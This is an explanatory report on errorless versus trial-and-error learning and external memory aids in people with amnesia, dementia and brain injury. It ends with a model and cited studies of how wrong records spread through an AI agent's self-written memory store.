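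In *Errorless Learning and Spaced Retrieval in Cognitive Rehabilitation*, Middleton and Schwartz cite the route study and the experiments by Evans and colleagues as evidence that trial and error often works better when a task requires deliberate recall. But the patients in the route study did equally well with both methods, so that study shows only that errorless learning had no advantage.

### Randomised trials of everyday tasks

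The clearest benefit in a randomised trial came in people whose main difficulty was planning, not memory. *Do Old Errors Always Lead to New Truths?* (Bertens, Kessels and colleagues, 2015) studied 67 outpatients with executive impairments after a brain injury, who had trouble planning, monitoring and correcting their own actions. All received eight sessions of goal management training, which teaches people to divide a task into steps, keep the goal in mind and check their progress. Therapists prevented mistakes in one group, while patients in the other learned by trial and error.

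Each patient worked on individually chosen everyday tasks, such as preparing a meal or sorting the mail. Assessors who did not know which training a patient had received then scored performance. The errorless group scored about 15 percentage points higher (d = 0.74). If scores follow a normal curve, the average patient in that group did better than roughly 77 percent of the other group. The trainers, who knew which method they had used, also judged that the errorless group had come closer to its goals. The patients' own ratings did not differ reliably.

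However, the groups also differed in instruction and practice. According to the trial's protocol, *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training*, the errorless group received cue cards and written instructions and practised each task in two sessions. The other group wrote plans without help for two sessions, practised each task in one session, and used a final session to improve the plans or practise further. Better instructions and more practice may explain some of the 15 points. The protocol scheduled no assessment after the end of treatment, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasted.

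The protocol also gives a reason for the benefit that does not depend on forgetting. People with executive impairments may fail to notice their mistakes, or may be unable to change what they do after feedback. In either case, remembering a correction would not help them.

Voigt-Radloff and colleagues found no advantage for errorless learning in the REDALI-DEM trial, which involved 161 people with mild to moderate dementia living at home, more than all nine studies in the 2012 meta-analysis combined. A therapist visited each patient for nine one-hour sessions and taught two tasks that the patient could no longer do alone, such as making a telephone call or writing a shopping list.

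In the errorless group, the therapist demonstrated each step and intervened before a mistake could happen. In the other group, patients tried the task without help for the first ten minutes. The therapist then asked questions and gave instructions if they were still stuck. Assessors who did not know which method each patient had been taught with rated videos from 1 (not performed as taught) to 7 (performed exactly as taught). The table gives the average ratings.

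| Task and method | Before training | Week 11 | Week 16 | Week 26 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First task, errorless | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| First task, trial and error | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Second task, errorless | 3.1 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Second task, trial and error | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

With both groups combined, patients performed better at week 16 than before training, and some of the gain remained at week 26 after two refresher sessions. The two methods did not differ reliably in scores at any point or in how much patients improved. However, the errorless group started lower on both tasks and gained about twice as much by week 16, though low scores tend to rise on a second measurement anyway. Given these averages, the trial is better evidence against a large advantage for errorless training than against a small one.

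The two groups also learned different mixes of tasks, because patients and therapists chose the tasks after the random assignment. Eleven patients in the errorless group learned to play a DVD, compared with one in the trial-and-error group. Six in the errorless group learned to find a telephone number, compared with 16 in the trial-and-error group. Voigt-Radloff and colleagues suggest that practical tasks may rely on forms of learning that dementia largely spares, and that the structure and feedback in both methods may have mattered more than the number of errors.

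*Do People With Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Benefit From Making Errors?* (Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues, 2017) found an advantage for error-based learning over errorless learning. The trial randomly assigned 54 adults with executive impairments after a severe head injury to one of the two methods, and each person had eight 90-minute sessions at home. Both groups spent the first four sessions learning to cook a stir-fry and the last four on tasks related to their own goals, such as running errands.

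Therapists in the errorless group showed patients each action and guided them through it. In the error-based group, the therapist first made deliberate mistakes while cooking, for the patient to find. Patients then predicted their own likely mistakes before they cooked. When a patient made a mistake, the therapist waited up to ten seconds, then suggested stopping to check, and gave a specific hint only if that failed.

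After the training, each patient baked a chocolate cake and made an omelette, which the training had not covered. The error-based group made about 36 errors on average and the errorless group about 43, after adjustment for education and earlier performance. The error-based group also judged their own abilities more accurately, measured against their caregivers' ratings. The groups did not differ on a test of planning a route on a zoo map, which had little in common with cooking.

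Six months later, the groups no longer differed in self-awareness or everyday competence. Ownsworth and colleagues did not repeat the cooking test, so it is unknown whether that benefit lasted. They had planned for 123 participants and compared ten outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. The cooking result deserves the most weight because they named it the main outcome in advance.

This trial and the one by Bertens and colleagues reached opposite results with similar kinds of patients and the same number of sessions. One likely reason is that Bertens and colleagues tested the tasks that patients had practised, while Ownsworth and colleagues tested new ones. Another is that therapists in the Bertens trial gave feedback after a mistake but no clues about how to solve the problem, while patients in the Ownsworth trial mainly practised looking for mistakes and fixing them. Both explanations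 are inferences, because no trial has directly compared the two kinds of errorful training.

### What learners lose when teachers prevent errors

Teachers usually prevent errors by supplying the answer, so the learner never practises retrieving it from memory. Middleton and Schwartz argue that this is a serious drawback. In one experiment they describe, people learned a list of 40 words. Some alternated between studying the list and trying to recall it, while others studied it three times before each attempt. A week later, the first group recalled 68 percent of the words and the second group 57 percent, although the second group had studied the list five more times than the first.

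The timing of practice matters too. In another experiment, people learned the definitions of unfamiliar words and were then tested three times on each. When the three tests came back to back, people recalled 19 percent of the definitions two days later. When five other items came before each test, they recalled 60 percent, even though they had done worse during training.

These were healthy learners, but Middleton and Schwartz also cite a direct comparison in people with memory impairments from brain injury or dementia. Testing them at gradually longer intervals worked better than standard errorless learning. In this kind of training, according to *Memory rehabilitation*, the therapist corrects a mistake at once and returns to the previous, shorter interval. The interval therefore grows only when the learner succeeds, and the learner makes few errors.

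This is evidence that retrieval helps, but it doesn't show that errors help, because a learner can retrieve an answer correctly nearly every time. The healthy older adults in the experiments by Lubinsky and colleagues remembered words better when they worked them out from clues that made mistakes unlikely. Ownsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their error-based group had more chances to retrieve the steps of a task, so their trial cannot separate the benefit of retrieval from the benefit of making mistakes.

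Middleton and Schwartz also object that the laboratory experiments made errorful learning worse than it would be in a clinic. Besides substituting another word when a patient guessed correctly, experimenters asked for several guesses when the patient might otherwise have said nothing. This is a fair criticism when deciding how to treat patients, but it doesn't undermine the laboratory evidence that a patient's own errors can cause harm.

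Studies of aphasia, a disorder of language, found no consistent harm from errors. In one, participants practised naming each picture 90 times. In the errorless method, they heard or saw the name and repeated it. In the errorful method, they received only the beginning of the name and never learned whether they were right. The errorful method worked at least as well. Many people with aphasia still know the word they are looking for and may recognise a wrong one when they say it, so they can partly correct themselves. An amnesic patient guessing which word an experimenter has in mind can't do this, so the result doesn't show that correction is unnecessary.

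Errorless learning may also limit what people can do with a new skill. *Memory rehabilitation* reports that it improves performance on trained tasks but carries over little to others. The direct evidence that learning with errors carries over better comes from the cooking test, where the dishes (cake, omelettes and stir-fry) were fairly similar tasks. In the dementia trial, neither method reduced patients' need for help with other daily activities.

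The remaining drawback of errorless training is that patients gain less self-awareness, because a therapist who prevents every mistake gives them little information about which mistakes to expect. The errorless group in the trial by Ownsworth and colleagues did become less depressed, anxious and stressed during training, perhaps because they met fewer reminders of their injuries, but their mood afterwards did not differ reliably from that of the error-based group.

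### Why errors help people with good memories

Healthy people can benefit from a wrong guess even when they had no chance of being right. Nate Kornell, Matthew Hays and Robert Bjork (2009) gave students a word such as "whale" and asked them to guess a loosely related word before showing them the answer, "mammal". The students later recalled more answers when they had first guessed wrongly than when they had only read them, even when both methods took the same total time.

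This seems to conflict with the word-stem experiments, in which healthy adults also did better without errors. The kind of guess probably explains the difference. Barbie Huelser and Janet Metcalfe (2012) found that wrong guesses helped when the cue and the answer were related in meaning, but not when they were unrelated. A guess about whales brings to mind knowledge that can help someone remember the answer "mammal". Guessing BLEAK doesn't help in this way with BLIND, because the two words share only their first letters.

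Trial-and-error learning may also have more lasting effects than errorless learning. *Functional network activity during errorless and trial‐and‐error color‐name association learning* (Yamashita, Shimokawa and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier reports of this in people in their twenties and in people with early dementia.

Brady Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, and then told them the correct answer. On a later test, people were more likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about. The usual explanation is that being confidently wrong is surprising, so people pay more attention to the correction.

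Those corrections can fade, even in people with normal memory. Andrew Butler, Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh (2011) found that after a week, the errors people had been most confident about were still the most likely to be corrected. But when people had forgotten the correct answer, they were more likely to repeat an error they had been confident about than one they had doubted.

In error training, learners explore a task and make many mistakes. *Integrating Errors into the Training Process* compared versions of this training and concluded that its benefits depended on telling learners how to treat errors.

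### When errors help

These results suggest that errors help when the correction is prompt and trustworthy and the learner later remembers it as a correction. No study has tested all three conditions together, and some have better evidence than others.

Memory for the correction is the best-supported explanation of why errors help some people and harm others. Direct comparisons show that errors harm severely amnesic patients on word-stem tasks and help healthy students on tasks where the guess and the answer are related. Memory's role in this difference is an inference, because the tasks differed as well as the people. The result from Butler and colleagues supports it, because people were more likely to repeat an old error when they had forgotten the correct answer.

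The dementia trial is harder to explain, because its patients probably forgot many corrections, yet trial and error worked about as well as errorless learning. In a practical task, the result of a mistake may correct the person each time. If someone presses the wrong button, the DVD does not play. Someone who gives a wrong word gets no such correction unless another person objects.

The claim that corrections must be trustworthy is also an inference, because none of these studies compared accurate corrections with false ones. The therapists and experimenters always knew the right answer, and "trial and error" included some form of accurate help in nearly every case.

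The case for correcting mistakes promptly is weaker still. Therapists waited up to ten seconds in the head-injury trial and ten minutes in the dementia trial, but the patients and tasks were too different for a comparison. The main argument for prompt correction is that a learner can repeat an uncorrected mistake and build on it.

An agent can meet part of this condition more easily than a patient, because its notes can keep a correction beside the mistake. Finding a trustworthy correction is harder. A coding agent gets quick feedback when its tests pass, but it can still have the wrong explanation, as in the invented example about version 2.

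## Trials and case reports of notebooks, pagers and diaries

Patients can also write corrections down. Many people with memory impairments use external aids, such as notebooks, diaries and pagers, to help them remember. According to *Memory rehabilitation*, people with brain injuries tend to prefer these aids to mental techniques such as imagery, and in one survey they most often used calendars, wall charts, notebooks and lists. But a person with severe amnesia cannot check an entry against their memory of the event, so they need another way to find out if it is wrong.

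Whether anything protects a person from a wrong entry in a notebook, pager or diary depends on who writes the entry, who checks it, when the person reads it, whether they trust it, and how anyone corrects or removes it. The coding agent in the invented example wrote its own note about version 2, checked it only against passing tests, and read and trusted it in every session. Deleting the note did not remove the broader rule based on it.

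### Pagers and other reminders

NeuroPage is a service that sends reminders to a person's pager at set times. Patients often forget to look in a notebook, but a pager goes off whether or not they remember it. Someone else can also manage the schedule, which helps patients who might forget to program a phone or electronic organiser themselves.

The main randomised trial of NeuroPage, published in 2001, included 143 people aged 8 to 83 who had problems with memory, planning, attention or organisation. Most had had a head injury or a stroke. The researchers monitored everyone for two weeks, then gave one group pagers for seven weeks while the other waited. The first group then returned its pagers and the second group received them.

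More than 80 percent of those who completed the 16 weeks were reliably better at everyday activities with the pager than at the start. These activities included looking after themselves, taking medication and keeping appointments. Most of those who improved were still doing better seven weeks after returning the pager.

That lasting benefit is good for patients but makes the trial harder to interpret. A crossover trial compares the same people with and without a treatment, which works best if the effect ends when the treatment does. The first group was still benefiting from the pager after giving it up, so their later weeks don't show how they would have done without ever having one. The fairest comparison is between the two groups during the first seven weeks, when only one had pagers. The 80 percent figure also excludes people who dropped out, who may have found the pager less useful.

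The lasting benefit also suggests that, besides reminding people, the pager may have helped them form routines that they kept up without it. However, the average may hide differences between patients. *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2007), which analysed 36 participants with strokes separately, reports that the pager's effects differed between people with stroke and people with head injury.

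Other electronic aids also help. A 2014 systematic review combined seven group studies, with 147 participants in total, that compared technology with a control condition. The average effect was very large, at 1.27 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person using the technology did better than about 90 percent of the comparison group.

The same review found 32 studies that followed individual patients before and after they received an aid. For 17 of these, with 36 patients, the reviewers calculated a statistic called the nonoverlap of all pairs (NAP). It compares every measurement without the aid to every measurement with it:

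$$\text{NAP} = \frac{W + \frac{1}{2}T}{n_A \, n_B}$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of measurements without and with the aid, $W$ is the number of pairs in which the patient did better with it, and $T$ is the number of ties. Suppose a patient completes 2, 3 and 3 tasks in three weeks without an aid, then 3, 5 and 6 tasks in three weeks with one. The patient did better with the aid in seven of the nine pairs and tied in two, so the result is 8/9, or 0.89. An aid that made no difference would score about 0.5. The average in the review was 0.85.

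These results are encouraging, but the studies are weak. On ten-point quality scales, the group studies averaged 4.45 and the single-patient studies 5.9. The seven pooled studies had only about 21 participants each, so the true effect is probably smaller than 1.27, but it would have to be far smaller to be negligible.

A later and broader review, *Preserving Prospective Memory in Daily Life*, supports the general conclusion. Jones, Benge and colleagues (2021) covered 73 studies of ways to improve prospective memory (remembering to do something in the future) and judged electronic aids the most comprehensive and cost-effective support for adults with brain injuries. *Memory rehabilitation* also describes a study in which handheld computers reduced memory failures more than non-electronic aids did.

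The result was less clear in *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with multiple sclerosis* (Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues, 2018), in which 38 people received reminders on their mobile phones. In the control condition, the same people received texts with news headlines or sports updates, so getting messages could not by itself explain any difference. Participants reported much less psychological distress when they received reminders (d = −0.84), but their scores on a questionnaire about everyday memory did not differ reliably. Such questionnaires cover many kinds of lapse, and reminders can prevent only the ones that somebody has planned for.

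The trials therefore give good evidence that reminders help people complete planned tasks, but much less evidence about what happens when an entry is wrong. A pager message usually states an intention, such as taking medication at eight o'clock, and somebody has usually arranged it in advance. An agent's lesson is a conclusion the agent drew for itself, so success with pagers does not show that such lessons are safe to rely on.

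A reminder that was correct when it was set can become wrong later. For example, a message telling a patient to take their tablets might lead to a second dose if they have already taken them. *Memory rehabilitation* describes a system that used sensors in the home to detect whether the person had already completed an activity, and gave a reminder only if it was still needed. Four of the five people who tried it found it helpful. The study was tiny, but the design is relevant to agents because the system checked the state of the world before it presented a reminder.

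One of the main difficulties patients have with notebooks is remembering to consult them. Agents have little trouble with this, because their standing instructions can include checking their notes. But this also means that an agent will read a false note as dependably as a true one.

### Teaching someone to use a notebook

A person with amnesia usually needs training to use a notebook, because they have to learn what belongs in it and when to look at it. *Memory rehabilitation* summarises a three-phase training method that McKay Sohlberg and Catherine Mateer (1989) developed. In the acquisition phase, the patient learns what each section of the notebook is for. In the application phase, they practise recording things in it. In the adaptation phase, they use it in everyday settings.

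Sohlberg and Mateer tested the method on a 19-year-old with severe memory problems. His notebook had sections for orientation (basic facts about where he was and what was happening), daily activities, appointments, transport, names and feelings. After six months of intensive training, he could use the notebook on his own. His memory remained very poor, but he needed little help with everyday tasks and got more done at work.

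A single case can't rule out that he improved for other reasons over six months, or benefited from the attention of his therapists. The case shows that someone with severe amnesia can learn to use a notebook, but not how many others could or which parts of the training mattered.

Therapists still use the same phases. *Compensatory and Lifestyle-Based Brain Health Program for Subjective Cognitive Decline* describes a planner for people who feel that their memory is getting worse. Each day has two pages, one for appointments and one for a to-do list and journal. Participants learn to review the calendar at set times every day and to enter all their activities. The separate sections also let a reader tell a plan from a reflection by where it is on the page, whereas the note about version 2 had no label to show which it was.

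Another way to prompt a check is to attach it to an existing habit. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke* recommends "when–then" plans, such as taking medication when brushing one's teeth in the morning. The same kind of plan could prompt someone to open a notebook.

People with amnesia can acquire these habits even if they cannot remember being trained, because they can often learn new procedures. In one study that Oudman and colleagues review, patients, some of them with Korsakoff's syndrome, practised reading mirror-written words. They kept the skill for 13 weeks without practice, even though they had trouble recognising the words they had read.

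In another study in their review, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome learned a method for squaring two-digit numbers over seven sessions. He could apply it as quickly as healthy people, but could not explain it or deal with exceptions. A patient may likewise learn to open a notebook at breakfast and follow its instructions without being able to decide what to do when an entry looks wrong. This is only an inference from one patient learning arithmetic, but it suggests that training someone to use an aid and training them to question it are separate tasks.

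People with milder impairments can do some of this checking themselves. In *Self-management preferences in patients with mild cognitive impairment*, one interviewee describes occasionally going through a notebook and copying the unfinished tasks onto the next page. This resembles consolidation in agents, because the person turns old notes into a shorter, more current list.

The method works only if the person can tell what they have done. Someone with severe amnesia would have to rely on ticking off each task when they did it. If they paid a bill but forgot to tick it off, they might copy "pay the bill" from page to page, and each copy would look newer than the original mistake. They could still catch the error by checking a bank statement, just as the agent could have caught its own by checking the log.

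### J.C.'s system

J.C. was 20 when an aneurysm burst in his brain. When he began rehabilitation, he could not remember anything from one minute to the next. Over the next ten years, he built and kept refining a system of notes and alarms that compensated for many of his problems. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997) describes how the system developed.

J.C. was a co-author of the report, which draws on ten years of notes by J.C., his aunt and his clinical psychologist. Using all three sets was a sensible way to reconstruct a history that J.C. could not remember. If his notes gave the wrong date for a change in his system, the other two sets might reveal the mistake, because separate records by people with different abilities were less likely to contain the same error than three copies of his own notes.

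That safeguard applies to the published history, however, and does not show that anyone checked his everyday entries in the same way. His ten years of using the system suggest that he found it trustworthy. He also revised it as he went along, but improving a system is different from correcting its entries. For example, a better alarm might get someone to read an address on time even if the address is wrong.

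The case shows that severe amnesia does not rule out an elaborate and lasting system of aids, but it cannot show why J.C. succeeded where others do not. He was young, had support from his family and his psychologist, and had years to experiment. *A Practical Framework for Understanding Compensatory Behaviour* (Wilson, 1996) used data from a long-term follow-up of people with memory impairments and found that age, the severity of the impairment and other cognitive problems were important predictors of how they managed later.

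Successful cases are also more likely to attract a detailed report. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* reports no evidence that Henry Molaison, the most studied amnesic patient, used written reminders, and suggests that he may have found diary entries difficult to write and to understand later. An entry only helps if the person can still understand it after forgetting why they wrote it.

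### Clive Wearing's diaries

Clive Wearing was an English musician and expert on Renaissance music. In March 1985, a brain infection left him with a memory span of only seconds and destroyed nearly all his memories. His wife, Deborah, recalls in Radiolab's *Clive* (2010) that she and others put a diary by his bed and wrote the first entries themselves, noting that he was in St Mary's Hospital, Paddington. They then encouraged him to write things down himself.

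Wearing constantly felt that he had become conscious for the first time. He would look at his watch and write that he had woken at 10:06. A minute later he would feel the same thing, write that he was now truly awake, and add "Ignore the last entry". In *The Abyss* (2007), the neurologist Oliver Sacks quotes an entry that puts the first awakening at 9:40 in the evening, "despite my previous claims". Wearing crossed this out and wrote that he had been fully conscious at 10:35, then cancelled that claim in the next entry. He filled hundreds of nearly identical pages and, by 2005, scores of volumes.

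Wearing wrote in the diary every few minutes, put times on his entries and corrected the earlier ones, but each correction replaced one false claim with another. He treated his latest impression as the most reliable evidence, and that impression was always wrong in the same way.

Taken together, the diary's many entries claiming a first awakening are good evidence that none of them was correct. By crossing out the earlier entries, Wearing rejected the evidence that could have corrected the new one. An agent can make the same mistake if it always prefers its newest note and discards whatever contradicts it.

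Sacks points out that other people with amnesia can usually work out that they wrote a diary entry if they see that it is in their own handwriting, even if they do not remember writing it. But when Deborah showed Wearing an entry, in a documentary filmed about a year after his illness, he agreed that it was in his handwriting and that he must have written it, yet said, "I know nothing about it at all", and insisted that he had never seen the book before.

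He therefore had some information about the provenance of the entry, but this did not make him trust it. The agent in the example, by contrast, trusted a note that had no provenance. A record of provenance can help only if the reader uses it to decide what to believe.

Sacks attributes Wearing's reaction to how quickly his perceptions vanished, which made it almost impossible to think anything through. Deborah once saw him cover and uncover a chocolate in his palm. He could feel that it had not moved, but each time he saw it he believed it was a new chocolate. This makes it less surprising that he doubted his diary. Sacks also suspected frontal lobe damage, which might have contributed by impairing Wearing's source memory.

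Wearing's crossed-out entries are a poor test of the earlier prediction that marking errors as errors should reduce the harm they do. He kept claiming to be newly awake even though his earlier entries saying so were crossed out. But the prediction concerns reliable marks, and Wearing crossed out entries because of the same mistaken belief that led him to write them. He also wasn't repeating the claim because he had read it. He would probably have felt newly awake with a blank page in front of him, so deleting the old entries would not have helped.

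The staff at Wearing's later home kept a more useful record. They called his outbursts about having been dead or unconscious his "deads" and counted them by the day or week to judge his state of mind. Their count could be accurate even though what he said was false. Similarly, his diary shows what he believed at 10:06, even though it is unreliable about when he woke up. The trajectory of the agent's botched diagnosis can be read in much the same way.

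J.C. trusted his notes and Wearing did not, which may partly explain why only J.C. succeeded, but the two men differed in too many other ways to be sure. Wearing was in his mid-forties, he lost nearly all memory of his past as well as his ability to form new memories, and his memory lasted only seconds. He also used his diary largely to record a feeling, whereas J.C. used his notes to organise his life. To find out how much trust matters, researchers would have to compare many patients with similar injuries, or change how much the same patients trusted their notes.

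### When a patient writes down something false

The closest clinical match to the agent's false note would be a patient who wrote down a false memory, forgot how the entry came about, and later relied on it. None of the trials or cases above follows such a patient, and such evidence appears to be scarce. In the best-known example, which is fictional, the hero of *Memento* deliberately writes himself a misleading clue, knowing that he will forget why he wrote it and act on it.

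Some people with brain injuries confabulate, meaning they produce false memories without intending to deceive anyone. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* explains that these patients feel strongly that they are right, resist correction and may act on what they believe. If such a patient kept a diary, they could write a false entry with complete confidence, so asking them whether they were sure would not reveal the error.

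It is harder to predict what they would do when they read the entry later. Sacks describes a patient who mistook him for about a dozen people within a few minutes, including a customer in the patient's delicatessen, a kosher butcher and another doctor. If this man had written down that Sacks was a butcher, he might have contradicted the note moments later, while another patient might have taken the same note, in their own handwriting, as proof. Wearing's case shows that a patient can reject their own entries, but not how common that is.

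One possible reason for the lack of evidence is that carers correct false entries without reporting them, or write most of the entries themselves. Another is that researchers tend to measure other things, such as the number of completed tasks in pager trials. *Methods to Enhance Verbal Communication* reviews eight studies of memory books for people with Alzheimer's disease. In one randomised trial that combined the books with training for carers, patients said more and gave more information in five-minute conversations. A false entry could go unnoticed in either kind of study, and in a memory book it might even give the patient more to say.

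Researchers could study the problem without planting false information. They could ask a carer to keep a separate record of a patient's day, then compare it with the patient's notebook to find entries that disagree. They would immediately correct any dangerous mistakes. For harmless ones, they could record whether the patient acted on the entry, questioned it or copied it onto a new page.

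## A model of how a stored mistake spreads

Clinical studies give little evidence of how far a false entry spreads once someone has written it down. For agents, simple arithmetic gives some idea of what to expect. The model below is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers.

### From one wrong record to the next

An agent retrieves one record from its memory store for each task, attempts the task and writes a new record. Let $x$ be the share of stored records that are wrong. After reading a right record, the agent makes a mistake with probability $e_0$. A wrong record raises that probability by $f$, which measures how strongly the agent follows wrong records. The agent's average error rate is then:

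$$e = e_0 + f x$$

Suppose $e_0$ is 0.10 and $f$ is 0.6. The agent then makes a mistake in 10 percent of tasks after reading a correct record and in 70 percent after reading a wrong one.

A write gate accepts wrong records with probability $a$ and right ones with probability $b$. The share of wrong records among the new ones is:

$$w = \frac{a e}{a e + b(1-e)}$$

New records make the store worse when $w$ is higher than $x$ and better when $w$ is lower, so the store settles where the two are equal.

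Without a gate, the agent stores everything, so $w$ equals $e$. Solving $x = 0.10 + 0.6x$ gives 0.25, so an agent that would fail 10 percent of tasks with a perfect store ends up failing 25 percent. In every 100 tasks, ten mistakes are new, those ten lead to six more, those six lead to 3.6, and so on up to a total of 25. The total would be 12.5 if $f$ were 0.2 and 50 if $f$ were 0.8.

Adding a gate that accepts 30 percent of wrong records and 90 percent of right ones lowers the long-run share of wrong records to about 4.7 percent and the error rate to 12.8 percent. In 1,000 tasks, the agent makes 128 mistakes, and the gate accepts about 38 of them. It also accepts about 785 of the 872 right records, so about 38 of the 823 accepted records, or roughly 4.7 percent, are wrong.

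Only the ratio of $a$ to $b$ affects this result. A gate that rejects 90 percent of right records and 90 percent of wrong ones keeps the store small but leaves the same share of it wrong.

Another option is to have no gate but make sure that half of all records are right, for example by having a person check them independently. The wrong share is then half of $e$, or about 7.1 percent.

| Store | Wrong records in the long run | Error rate |
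|---|---:|---:|
| No gate | 25% | 25% |
| Gate accepts 30% of wrong and 90% of right records | 4.7% | 12.8% |
| Gate accepts 10% of both | 25% | 25% |
| No gate, half of all records verified | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Gate accepts 90% of wrong and 30% of right records | 81% | 59% |

Neither a gate nor verified records can bring the error rate below 10 percent, because the agent makes mistakes at that rate even with a perfect store.

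The share of wrong records can also take a long time to reach its long-run level. If an agent without a gate starts with 100 correct records and never deletes anything, about 12.5 percent of its store is wrong once it holds 570 records, and 15 percent once it holds 1,000. A short trial could make such a store look much safer than it is.

### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that every record has the same chance of retrieval and that $f$ is constant. Neither is true of real agents.

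In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave five models plausible but wrong advice during web-browsing tasks. The models followed it at the first step in 63 to 72 percent of cases, close to the 0.6 used for $f$ above. But $f$ measures added mistakes, and following bad advice did not always turn a success into a failure. On tasks where a model followed the advice, its success rate fell by 2 to 26 percentage points, and only the two largest drops were statistically reliable. The models already failed more than half of these tasks without the advice, which limited how far their success rates could fall. For these models and tasks, 0.6 is probably too high.

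An agent's existing knowledge also affects how often it repeats a stored mistake. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models only false records, then asked them for the capitals of real places. The models repeated the false answer 71 percent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 percent of the time for those they knew best.

Their main experiment followed a store as an agent added its own answers. Each store began with ten records of a figure for an invented company, and in nine of them one digit was wrong. At each of 150 steps, a model read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store. If $c(x)$ is the chance of a false answer and $n$ is the number of records, the expected change in the wrong share at each step is approximately:

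$$\Delta x = \frac{c(x) - x}{n}$$

This has the same form as the model above without a gate, where $c(x)$ is the straight line $e_0 + fx$. The measured curves were not straight. When the eight records disagreed, most models' rate of false answers was lower than the fraction of records that were false, but when all eight were false, these models almost always gave a false answer.

Of 220 runs, 173 ended with more than 51 percent of the stored records false, 39 with less than 31 percent, and only eight in between. The two most extreme runs of one model, Gemma 3 27B, began with almost the same evidence. In both, seven of the first eight records it read were false. The model still gave the right answer in one run, whose store ended 7 percent false, but gave the false answer in the other, whose store ended 99 percent false. An average such as 25 percent may therefore describe very few real stores.

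Chen and colleagues showed by simulation that this split depends on models copying more when they see more false records. But they could not fully explain the split. According to the equation, four of the five models should have drifted towards the truth even from a store that was 90 percent false, but most of those models' runs drifted away from it.

The timing of correct records also mattered, and the calculation with half the records verified ignores it. Chen and colleagues made 15 of the 150 new records correct and varied only when these arrived. When they came first, 20 percent of runs ended with mostly false records. The figure was 33 percent when they were evenly spaced, 40 percent when they came last, and 47 percent with no verified records. One correct record changes a store of ten much more than a store of 150. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same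 in a repeat with 220 runs for each schedule.

A gate's quality can also change as the store changes. Chen and colleagues tried a gate based on agreement with the majority. Once most records were false, it accepted the false answer and rejected the correction. This is the last row of the table, where $a$ is greater than $b$ and the gate makes the store worse.

Agents usually retrieve the records most similar to the current task instead of choosing at random. When the models in this experiment used a similarity search, they read the same eight records at every step. Stores that began 10 percent false ended mostly false in 3 percent of these runs, compared with 53 percent under random retrieval. Stores that began 90 percent false always ended mostly false. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more an agent's current task resembled the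 task in a retrieved record, the more closely its output resembled that record. A wrong record may therefore do a lot of damage to a few similar tasks and almost none to others. The coding agent's note about version 2 is worse because the agent reads it in every session, however small a part of the store it is.

Finally, the model assumes that nobody corrects a wrong record after the agent has stored it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, analyse a store with a fixed number of entries that an agent overwrites. If a right entry becomes wrong with probability at most $\gamma$ at each update, and a wrong one becomes right with probability at least $\lambda$, the long-run share of wrong entries is:

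$$x \le \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + \lambda}$$

For example, if 2 percent of correct entries become wrong at each update and 6 percent of wrong entries are corrected, a quarter of the store is wrong in the long run. Raising the correction rate to 18 percent reduces this to a tenth. So correcting old entries can make up for a weak gate, if the corrections are right more often than the original entries.

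### How one flawed lesson leads to another

An agent that stores lessons can make mistakes both while doing a task and while working out what to learn from it. The model's single error rate combines both kinds. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) separates them and uses the term "self-confirmation trap" only when a lesson endorses a mistake the agent made during the task. In its example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores the advice to reorder them and try again.

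Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how such a lesson can lead to another with the same mistake. The agent retrieves the lesson and acts on it, producing a new trajectory. A model later infers a new lesson from that trajectory and repeats the mistake, even if it never sees the original lesson. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. They use the term error propagation when the agent simply retrieves and reuses the stored mistake.

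They split the chance of this happening, each time a model writes a lesson, into three factors:

$$\Pr(\text{flawed ancestry, flawed lesson, stored}) = q \, \alpha \, \eta$$

The first factor, $q$, is exposure, the chance that at least one trajectory behind the new lesson comes from a run in which the agent had a flawed lesson in its input. The second, $\alpha$, is generation, the chance that the new lesson is flawed given that exposure. The third, $\eta$, is admission, the chance that the agent then stores the flawed lesson.

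Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all new lessons have this exposure, 40 percent of those are flawed, and the agent stores 90 percent of the flawed ones. The chance that a new lesson meets all three conditions is $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.9$, or 18 percent. If a gate let through only 30 percent of the flawed ones, the chance would fall to 6 percent.

Different policies act on each factor:

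- Exposure depends on which trajectories the agent retrieves. It falls to zero if the agent excludes every run that had a flawed lesson in its input, but this requires provenance showing which lessons each run used.
- Generation depends on how the model writes lessons and what evidence it has. Showing it a failed run beside a successful one, for instance, might help it notice the mistake.
- Admission depends on the write gate. Wang and colleagues also tested an agent that discards every lesson after use, which rules out admission altogether.

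A positive $q\alpha\eta$ means only that flawed lessons can reproduce. It does not show that they multiply, because $\alpha$ is not the number of new flawed lessons that each old one produces. It may be no higher than the rate of flaws among lessons with no flawed ancestry. If 40 percent of those are flawed too, the ancestry makes no difference. The formula also covers only a single write with the store in a given state, and all three factors can change as the store does. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that the formula proves neither growth nor inevitable decline.

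Flawed lessons are also hard to identify. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on tasks where it did not. This test could flag a harmless lesson if the agent retrieved it mostly for difficult tasks.

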